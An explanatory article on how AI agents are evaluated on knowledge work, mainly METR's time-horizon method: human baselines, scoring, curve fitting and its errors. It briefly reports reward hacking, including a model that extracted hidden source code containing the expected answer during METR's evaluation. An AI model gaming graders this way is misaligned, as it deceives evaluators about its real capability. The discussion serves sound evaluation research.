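# Measuring AI agents on knowledge work: human-timed tasks, judged scores and what the numbers mean

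## What does it take to measure an AI agent on knowledge work?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a folder of files. A language model only produces text, so it needs software around it, called the harness or scaffold, to act. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness also has to suit the model. GPT-2, a model from 2019, fails completely in the loop that works for recent models, according to a researcher interviewed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

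Knowledge work is work whose main output is information or decisions, such as code, analyses, contracts or reports. A task's deliverable is the finished product it requires. Exams are a convenient way to test a model's professional knowledge because they come with answer keys. But *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers don't spend their time answering bar exam questions. Professional work also rarely has an answer key. For example, a thorough market scan would not be adequate as due diligence for an acquisition, even if both concerned the same company. So researchers build task suites, which are fixed sets of tasks meant to resemble real work, run agents on them, and grade the deliverables.

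### One task, from instructions to score

METR, a research non-profit, runs the best-known suite of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists one of its tasks, "munge_data", which involves writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another by inferring the conversion rules from example files.

A task like this has written instructions, some starter files, and a scoring function, which is code that inspects the submitted work and returns a number between 0 and 1. METR also gives each task a human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to do it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for the conversion script is 56 minutes.

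The harness then passes the instructions to the agent. A sensible agent will open the example files, guess at the rules, write a script, run it, compare the output with the examples and revise. When the agent submits its work, the scoring function runs. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* prescribes six independent runs per task. Afterwards, reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work, and confirm that the agent had enough budget to finish.

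Suppose four of the six runs pass. The agent then has a 67% success rate on a 56-minute task. This is one data point among many, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the current version of the suite in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The calculation does not include the agent's own working time.

### Four steps and the judgements in them

Measures of AI agents on knowledge work differ a good deal in detail, but their builders all have to use judgment in choosing tasks, determining how difficult those tasks are, scoring the attempts and combining the scores into a result.

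Choosing tasks means deciding which pieces of work will stand for the rest. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein gave AXRP three reasons for this. The risks that most concern METR involve those fields, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the results, which is hard to arrange for a short story. The last reason gives every suite builder an incentive to favor such work, because tasks that a program can check are easier to include. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, and that sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing. A suite made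 of self-contained tasks leaves most of that out.

The choice also depends on what agents can already do. A lead author at METR concedes that builders mostly write tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two, and that this may bias the selection even when they try to be fair to both people and models. Once the best agents solve nearly everything in a suite, it can no longer measure how capable they are, which researchers call saturation. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

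An evaluation also needs a measure of task difficulty, because "solved 60% of the suite" means little to a reader who does not know how hard the suite was. METR uses the time tasks take humans, rather than asking people to rate tasks from 1 to 10 or counting how many people succeed at each. Rein favors time because other benchmarks already cover rare expertise, and models that solve Olympiad mathematics have still struggled with errands such as booking a flight. He thinks time is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he calls this an open question. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, reasonably objected that timing only people who can do a task makes multiplying 67 by 34 by hand look as hard as solving a simple differential equation, since each takes them a couple of minutes. Rein's reply is in effect that this is intended, because the aim is to factor expertise out. That is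 coherent, but it means human time measures only one kind of difficulty.

When a task is measured by how long it takes a person, the result depends on who that person is. Rein gives the example of writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30 minutes.

Scoring requires a definition of success, whether the grader is a program, a person or another language model. Anthropic proposes that a definition is good enough if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Tasks can fail this test because of ordinary oversights. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, found that a task can ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails through no fault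 of its own. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight for a simulated customer and found a loophole in the airline's policy. This gave the customer a better solution than the task's designers had foreseen, but the run counted as a failure.

A customer might say an AI agent failed when the airline would say it succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three things that a single mark for "success" combines: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action it took. A grader can judge one of these accurately and another poorly.

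Finally, the evaluator must choose how to combine several hundred marks into one number. Suppose an agent passes a task 75% of the time and gets three tries. If the runs are independent, the chance that all three pass is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An engineer who can discard bad attempts may care about getting at least one pass, while a company that puts the agent in front of customers should care about how often all three pass.

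Evaluators also have to choose how to weight tasks. METR's suite contains families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. Counting the family as nine tasks, or as one, would also be defensible, and would change the result whenever agents do unusually well or badly on that family.

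### Three designs

The suites differ most in what they hold an agent's work up against.

METR's design uses the time people take to do tasks as its scale. A fitted curve then gives the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which its expected success rate is 50%, or 80% where stated. This unit is attractive because people who have never heard of the suite understand hours, and because tasks that take seconds can share a scale with tasks that take a working day.

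A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Reading it as the time an agent can work alone is probably the most common mistake in the subject. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and spending two hours on a five-minute task would not raise an agent's horizon. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the suite covers only a few technical fields. The human times are those to expect from a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The 50% success rate combines tasks the agent can do, tasks it cannot do and tasks it sometimes completes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours,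 it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Much knowledge work cannot be scored automatically, because no program can establish that a legal memo is sound or that a slide deck would satisfy a client. One alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a professional and an agent each produce a deliverable for the same task, and a grader who knows the field picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI built GDPval, its measure of economically valuable work, on such comparisons. The agent's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, and graders rely on their own expertise instead of an explicit definition of quality. But the score also depends on the professional's work, so it rises if the professional was careless. The better of the two deliverables may also still be unfit for use.

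Graders using a rubric compare the agent's work with a list of criteria, often weighted, instead of with a professional's deliverable. For an agent that handles a refund for an angry customer, Anthropic suggests criteria such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and whether its answer was based on the refund policy it had looked up. Either a person or a model can do the marking, and a model is much cheaper. Writing the rubric still takes expert judgement, because somebody has to decide what deserves points and how many. Anything the rubric omits earns nothing, however much a client would care about it. Vague criteria also lead to inconsistent marks, which is one reason Anthropic recommends regularly checking model graders against human experts.

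### Reliability and construct validity

Each of these numbers should be reliable and have construct validity. A number is reliable if repeating the measurement under the same conditions would give the same result. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes, measures something abstract indirectly, so its builders first have to define the abstract thing and then show that the benchmark measures it. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which is why they have distinguished reliability from construct validity since the 1950s.

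A score can be perfectly reliable and still mean very little. In the airline section of τ-bench, an agent handles bookings for simulated customers and passes a task if and only if the airline's database ends up in the expected state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts this rule as a strength because it removes opinion from the grading. But some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The expected final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

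An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unaltered. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial agent that returns empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a strong model when the suite appeared in 2024, had passed 35%. Some later models also scored below the trivial agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks in one harness. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54%, but GPT-5 at its medium setting reached 30% and OpenAI's o3 reached 20%. The comparison is rough because the set-ups may differ, but the trivial agent's higher score clearly does not mean that it is better at airline service than GPT-5.

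Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the trivial agent does the same thing every time and would score 38% on every run. A pass is supposed to indicate knowledge of airline tickets, which this agent lacks. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They distinguish it from a failure of outcome validity, where the grader passes work that does not accomplish the task, as when faulty code passes an incomplete set of tests. Of ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

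The gap is harder to spot for the time horizon because it can exist even when nothing in the suite is broken. METR estimates the human time at which an agent has an even chance of success on METR's tasks, but readers usually want to know something like the agent's "ability to do software work". Nguyen and Fithian argue that inferring the second from the first requires, among other things, that the tasks represent real ones, that human time means the same thing from task to task, and that it predicts which tasks will be hard for an agent. More runs of the same agents on the same tasks can narrow the error bars, but they can't show whether the tasks resemble the work that people are paid to do.

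## How is the human time of a task established?

METR calls a person's timed attempt at a task a baseline, and the person a baseliner. For the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The baselines cover three task suites, HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, and METR measured time differently in each.

### HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the tasks that take longer than a minute. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of the suite, reports that the full suite has 189 tasks in 78 families. Kwa and colleagues used 97 tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours.

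The HCAST baseliners are outside contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. For the original paper, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, on a platform called Vivaria, but without AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio and reviewed the recordings to catch cheating.

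Every task has a target score that baseliners, and later agents, must reach to succeed. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the other baseliners.

The recorded time also includes reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead hardly matters on a task of several hours. Short HCAST tasks that add up to an hour therefore involve less actual work than a single one-hour task.

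RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one of them, the baseliner has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Because the script could always be a little faster, the task has no natural end. METR therefore fixed the time at eight hours and told baseliners from the same pool to get the best score they could. The pass mark for agents is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. METR thus chose the human time of a RE-Bench task rather than measured it, and used the baselines only to determine how good the work has to be. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge may have raised their scores. If so, the pass mark is higher than unaided people would have set.

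SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, has 66 questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them to measure early models like GPT-2, which fail all longer tasks. METR's own employees served as baseliners and used a custom web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every run, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds. The clock starts after the general instructions and stops when the person picks an answer. Three or four people answered each question, and METR discarded five of the original 71 questions because more than one baseliner got them wrong.

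METR then puts all three suites on a single scale. Kwa and colleagues notice a jump in agents' success rates where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. The change in how human time is measured may contribute to the jump, but the tasks also change there, from picking one answer to carrying out many steps.

### From several runs to one number

Suppose four people attempt the same HCAST task. Three succeed, after one, two and eight hours, and the fourth fails after eight hours. METR's rule is to drop the failed run and take the geometric mean of the others, which means multiplying the three times together and taking the cube root. The result is 2.5 hours. Other rules give quite different answers from the same four runs:

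| Rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successful runs (METR's rule) | 2.5 hours |
| Geometric mean, with the failed run counted as 8 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successful runs | 3.7 hours |
| Log-normal fit, with the failed run counted as "more than 8 hours" | 4.0 hours |

The case for the geometric mean is fairly good. Baseline times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so people differ by factors (one takes twice as long as another) rather than by a fixed number of minutes. One very slow run therefore pulls the arithmetic mean far above what most people needed, while the geometric mean stays close to the middle. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that using arithmetic means instead would raise the times by about 25%.

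Dropping the failed runs is harder to justify, because only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues do so partly because METR would need many more baselines to work out, for each task, how the chance of success rises with time spent. They also argue that people often fail for reasons that have nothing to do with agents, such as getting bored or not knowing the field. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, since they could then move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

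Whether the rule is right therefore depends on why people failed. If the fourth baseliner in the example quit to find better-paid work, we learn nothing from the failed run about the length of the task. If this person instead worked hard for eight hours and hit a dead end where an agent could also get stuck, we learn that the task can take more than eight hours, but METR's rule discards that information. The last row of the table keeps it by using survival analysis, a family of methods for analyzing durations when some were cut short.

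In real data, accounting for failed human attempts raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reworks METR's calculation. This independent analysis was posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong and has not been peer reviewed. AI wrote practically all of the code, which the author has published. Kwa and colleagues agree on the direction of the effect, saying that counting only successes makes the human times too short and so understates what agents can do.

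They expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. The people who finish a very hard task are also probably better, on average, than the people who attempt it, so its human time would come from a stronger group than the human time of an easy task that everyone completes.

### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues at METR tested how much the time a task takes depends on who does it, using work from METR's own code repository. They collected five recent issues (requests to fix or add something in the code) and split one in two because it contained two separate jobs. They recorded how long the repository's regular maintainers needed, then gave some of the issues to outside contractors.

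Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes each. Contractors took 81, 69 and 93 minutes, though the 69-minute run was on a slightly different version of the issue. On a fourth issue, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113. The contractor's solution scored only 0.25 out of 1, which means it still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so an acceptable solution would have taken even longer. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainer, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance even in a sample of only four issues.

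The maintainers knew the code, had seen similar bugs before, and knew which tools the project used, but they weren't necessarily better programmers. The contractors had to stop and ask what one of those tools was.

Kwa and colleagues then ran agents on the same issues, using three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). The agents did much worse than expected if the issues were five-minute tasks, and about as well as expected if they were 90-minute tasks. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten Python files, took them less than five minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs. So contractor time predicted the agents' results better than maintainer time did. But agents and contractors got stuck for different reasons. The models knew the tools well and seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase.

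A task therefore has no single human time. Five minutes for a maintainer and 93 minutes for a newcomer to the project are both correct for the same issue, and METR's scale uses the newcomer's time. A manager deciding whether to give an issue to an agent or a maintainer needs the maintainer's time. If the ratio from these four issues held generally, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer between about 7 and 24 minutes.

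The advantage insiders have on the repository issues probably doesn't hold generally. METR designs its HCAST tasks to be self-contained, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them. That makes the times a fairer measure of the tasks in the suite, but it doesn't help anyone apply the result to work inside a company, where most tasks are more like the repository issues.

### Are the baseliners the right people?

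In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and has not been upfront about it. He thinks the sample undermines the whole exercise and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Each task has only a small sample of human runs. Excluding SWAA, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful runs across about 80 tasks, or between three and four per task. People's completion times also differ a lot. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical spread between baseliners would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 if it affected every task in the same direction. If we treat that factor as one standard deviation, the geometric mean of four runs is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

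Yet a small sample of human times per task has a limited effect on an agent's horizon. The horizon depends on many tasks, so human times that are too long on some tasks partly offset times that are too short on others. In the same reanalysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, which changes little because METR's intervals were already wide.

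Bias is a more serious objection because it doesn't average out, but its direction depends on the comparison group. METR's baseliners have better credentials than most professionals and are probably faster, so timing ordinary programmers instead would probably give an agent a longer horizon. Kwa writes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the baseliners, so timing them would shorten the horizon. Timing maintainers on their own code would shorten it much further. Witkin is right that the baseliners' times don't describe people in general, though the same would be true of any other group's times.

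Kwa replies in the METR article that different conventions about human time could shift a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that it was most important to apply the same conventions throughout. This answers Witkin's objection for comparisons between models. If the same kind of person was timed on all the tasks, a model with twice the horizon of another has improved on it, whatever one thinks of the unit. The reply does not support claims such as "this agent can do what a professional does in four hours", which depend on which professional is meant. Given the contractors' times above, 1.25 also looks like a very low estimate of how much the choice of person can change the horizon.

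Another objection uses METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues treated the baseliners as agents and calculated their 50% time horizon. It was about 1.5 hours, though one would expect about eight, since METR was willing to pay them for that long. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes. Taken literally, this means that a model released in April 2025 had already overtaken a group of skilled professionals working in their own fields.

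Kwa and colleagues at METR consider the baseliners' horizon of around 1.5 hours artificially low because so many failures seemed to come from the payment scheme. That is plausible, but it is an impression from looking at the failures, and they don't say what share of them the scheme explains. An experiment that rewarded people for persisting would help to settle the question. If the horizon then rose to near eight hours, METR would be right both to dismiss the low figure and to drop the failed runs. If it stayed at around 1.5 hours, the failures would reflect the tasks themselves, and METR's human times for the longer tasks would be too short.

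A human time of four hours means that the people who finished the task took about four hours. Many people who tried the longer tasks did not finish, so a skilled person who starts a four-hour task will not necessarily finish it in that time.

### Times that nobody measured

When METR has no successful baseline for a task, it uses an estimate. In the original paper, this applied to 21 of 169 tasks, all from HCAST. *Think Fast* describes the estimate as a forecast by the person who created the task. According to Kwa and colleagues, the estimates also drew on similar tasks with successful baselines and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions. Those runs show that a task is possible, but they didn't follow the strict conditions of a baseline, and METR's own staff did many of them.

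Estimates are much more common among the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Five of those 31 have a measured human time, down from six before the update, and the other 26 have only estimates. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks across the suite in the same update.

The reason is largely cost. If one attempt in four succeeds on an eight-hour task, and failed attempts last about as long as successful ones, METR has to pay for about 32 hours of skilled work to get one usable time. A baseliner whose pay stops after eight hours can't realistically supply a time for a task rated at 30 hours. Kwa admits that the team did as little work as it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because making tasks and timing people were both very expensive.

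SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, provides some evidence of how well people estimate task times. Its annotators estimated, without timing anyone, how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave some of the issues to their contractors and found that the estimates were systematically too low, particularly for the easiest issues. Part of the discrepancy may be that the contractors had not spent those few hours getting to know the code.

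Weaker models solve mostly easy issues, so if the annotators' times for those issues are too short, the weaker models' horizons will be too short as well, and progress from weaker to stronger models will look faster than it was. With the annotators' times, horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators' errors may explain some of this difference. The times for the long tasks in METR's suite could also be wrong, and nobody can check this without timing people on them.

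### What errors in human time do to the trend

METR's main defense is that it cares more about how fast horizons grow than about any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice as long, every agent's horizon would double, but horizons would still take the same time to double. Errors in the length of horizons also affect forecasts less than errors in their growth rate. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and calculated when agents would reach a horizon of one working month. Halving all horizons delays that date by about seven months, whereas halving the growth rate delays it by almost five years.

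Random errors in the human times for individual tasks also have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying each time by a random factor, drawn from the spread observed among real baselines, and recalculating the trend thousands of times. Kwa reports in the METR article that this barely changed the results. He also argues that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000.

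His colleague Tom Cunningham sees a problem with this for recent models, because most of the long tasks have no baselines. If METR consistently over- or underestimates how long those tasks take humans, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

An error in the human times of the longest tasks can badly distort the last year of a trend while barely changing the long-run trend. Suppose the best agent's measured horizon goes from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks rated at 16 hours would really take people 8, the horizon has only doubled twice, or once every six months. Anyone who took the first figure at face value would see an acceleration that didn't happen. But the full range of the suite covers about 13 doublings, so removing one changes the average doubling time by only about 8%.

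That is a reason to trust METR's two headline rates to different degrees. In METR's update, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The second figure depends much more on long tasks, because those tasks separate recent models from one another.

ErnestScribbler is mostly reassuring about the growth rate, which changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The author adds that the available data could not rule out one bias, which is that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, hard tasks would look too short relative to easy ones, and METR would be underestimating progress, the opposite of the error in the example above. We can't tell which error is larger, or whether they roughly cancel out, without more data on who attempted which task or more baselines for the long ones.

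METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. If METR has timed as few people on the new tasks as it did on the long tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, Cunningham's worry applies even more strongly to them.

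The open-ended tasks are also hard to time because they have no obvious end point. In one, the agent has to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score for usefulness. A person could spend a day or a month on this, and the result would be better with more time. METR could fix the time in advance and compare the quality of the work, as it did for RE-Bench, but then the designers would again be choosing the human time.

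## How do task times and results become a time horizon?

Once METR has a human time for every task and knows which runs an agent passed, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from human time alone. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

### The curve and its slope

The formula is easiest to state in odds. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about 4.6 at 99%. METR assumes that an agent's log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, so each doubling of human time takes away the same amount:

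log-odds of success = slope × log₂(horizon ÷ human time)

When the human time equals the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and the agent has a 50% chance of completing the task. METR estimates the horizon and the slope separately for each agent.

Take two agents with the same horizon of 120 minutes, one with a slope of 0.6 per doubling and the other with a slope of 0.9. The formula predicts these success rates:

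| Human time | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds of success are 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, that is 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3 halvings from the 50% horizon of 120 minutes, which gives about 24 minutes. With a slope of 0.9, it is about 1.5 halvings, which gives about 41 minutes. So although the two agents have the same 50% horizon, someone who needs work to succeed four times out of five could give the second agent tasks 1.7 times as long.

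METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, and any error in the slope changes it. The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as for older models. Those figures imply a slope of only about 0.4 per doubling of task length.

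### What goes into the fit

METR chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a standard method called maximum likelihood. For each task, the fit uses the agent's success rate over several runs. In the data for METR's March 2026 note, agents typically had eight runs per task rather than the usual six.

Extra runs on the same task add less information than they would if runs were independent. If six runs were independent tosses of a fair coin, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. Across all tasks, including the very easy and very hard ones, Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous if the fitted curves are right and runs are independent. The actual figure is 83%. An agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so a seventh run mostly repeats what the first six showed, and a run on a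 new task would be more informative.

Similar tasks provide overlapping evidence, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. The 20 tasks in the largest family together count as about four and a half independent tasks. METR found that removing these weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. This used to matter little, but when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Scoring such a run as a pass credits the agent with work it didn't do, while scoring it as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly,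 which nobody knows. Choosing a different curve can't fix this, because any curve would be fitted to the same passes and failures.

### How precise is a horizon?

METR computes error bars with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by repeatedly resampling the existing data. A computer draws task families at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it draws tasks from those families and agent runs on those tasks, then fits a new curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

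The first four rows below come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update of January 2026, and the last is the estimate Lee reported that April.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
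| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 13 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 was much wider on the original suite, which had far fewer long tasks. It ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. According to The Decoder, METR attributed the upper end to noise from limited data.

To find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR has little evidence of where its limit is. The upper end of the model's interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the curve keeping the same shape beyond METR's data. David Rein of METR, in a comment Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

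Although these intervals overlap heavily, we can be more confident in ranking Opus 4.6's horizon above GPT-5's than in the published value of either. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all the models attempt largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for their length, the estimated horizons of all the models will be too long.

### The March 2026 fix

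On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made every curve too shallow. Its software had been maximizing the likelihood minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull slopes toward zero.

For a strong agent, a shallower curve means a longer 50% horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks hard enough to make it fail. A curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 reaches 50% at about 10 hours, while one with a slope of 0.5 reaches it at almost 14 hours. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak agents, the mistake tended to shorten the 50% horizon, and it generally lowered 80% horizons for all models. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 dates from before the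 fix, so the mistake probably lowered it too.

METR then looked for other choices that might matter as much and found a problem with the logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail even very easy ones. Maximum likelihood fitting gives confident wrong predictions a large penalty. The penalty for a failure is ten times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 50%. Fitting reduces this penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which again raises the 50% horizon for strong agents.

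METR tested how much failures on short tasks affect the time horizon by recalculating it as if Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The model's headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when results improve, but the 50% horizon did because a few failures on tasks of seconds or minutes affect where the fitted curve crosses 50%, many hours away.

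METR tried eleven alternatives. One gives all agents the same slope. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which makes a failure on a trivial task less improbable under the model. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimize squared errors, which limits the penalty for a confident wrong prediction. The most flexible assume no particular formula and follow the observed success rates, as a rolling average does.

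For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's current method of fitting the curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. Using one slope for all agents predicted best, but several other methods, including METR's current one, did about equally well. We therefore can't tell much from the data about which curve is right, and for Opus 4.6 the choice changes the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

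That is still less than the uncertainty from the tasks themselves, which METR often puts at a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals leave out errors in the human times, and a rough correction for these would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by another 25% to 40%. Most of the changes METR considered would also shorten the horizons, so the 50% horizons of the strongest models are more likely too long than too short.

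### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's straight line implies that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 by letting the line bend. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

Their first model replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. They required only that the curve never fall as human time rises, and they used the same curve for all 26 systems. The curve converts the time a task takes a person into how difficult the task is for an AI.

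The second model adds item response theory, a family of methods for scoring tests. These methods use the pattern of answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is. The two estimates depend on each other, because a question is hard if even strong students get it wrong, and students show they are strong by getting hard questions right. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer depend only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

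Nguyen and Fithian treat the AI systems as students and METR's tasks as test questions. In their model, a task's difficulty depends on its human time, through the spline, with adjustments for the task's family and for the task itself. A ten-minute task that most systems fail can therefore have a higher difficulty than other ten-minute tasks. The model also accounts for how repeated runs tend to agree.

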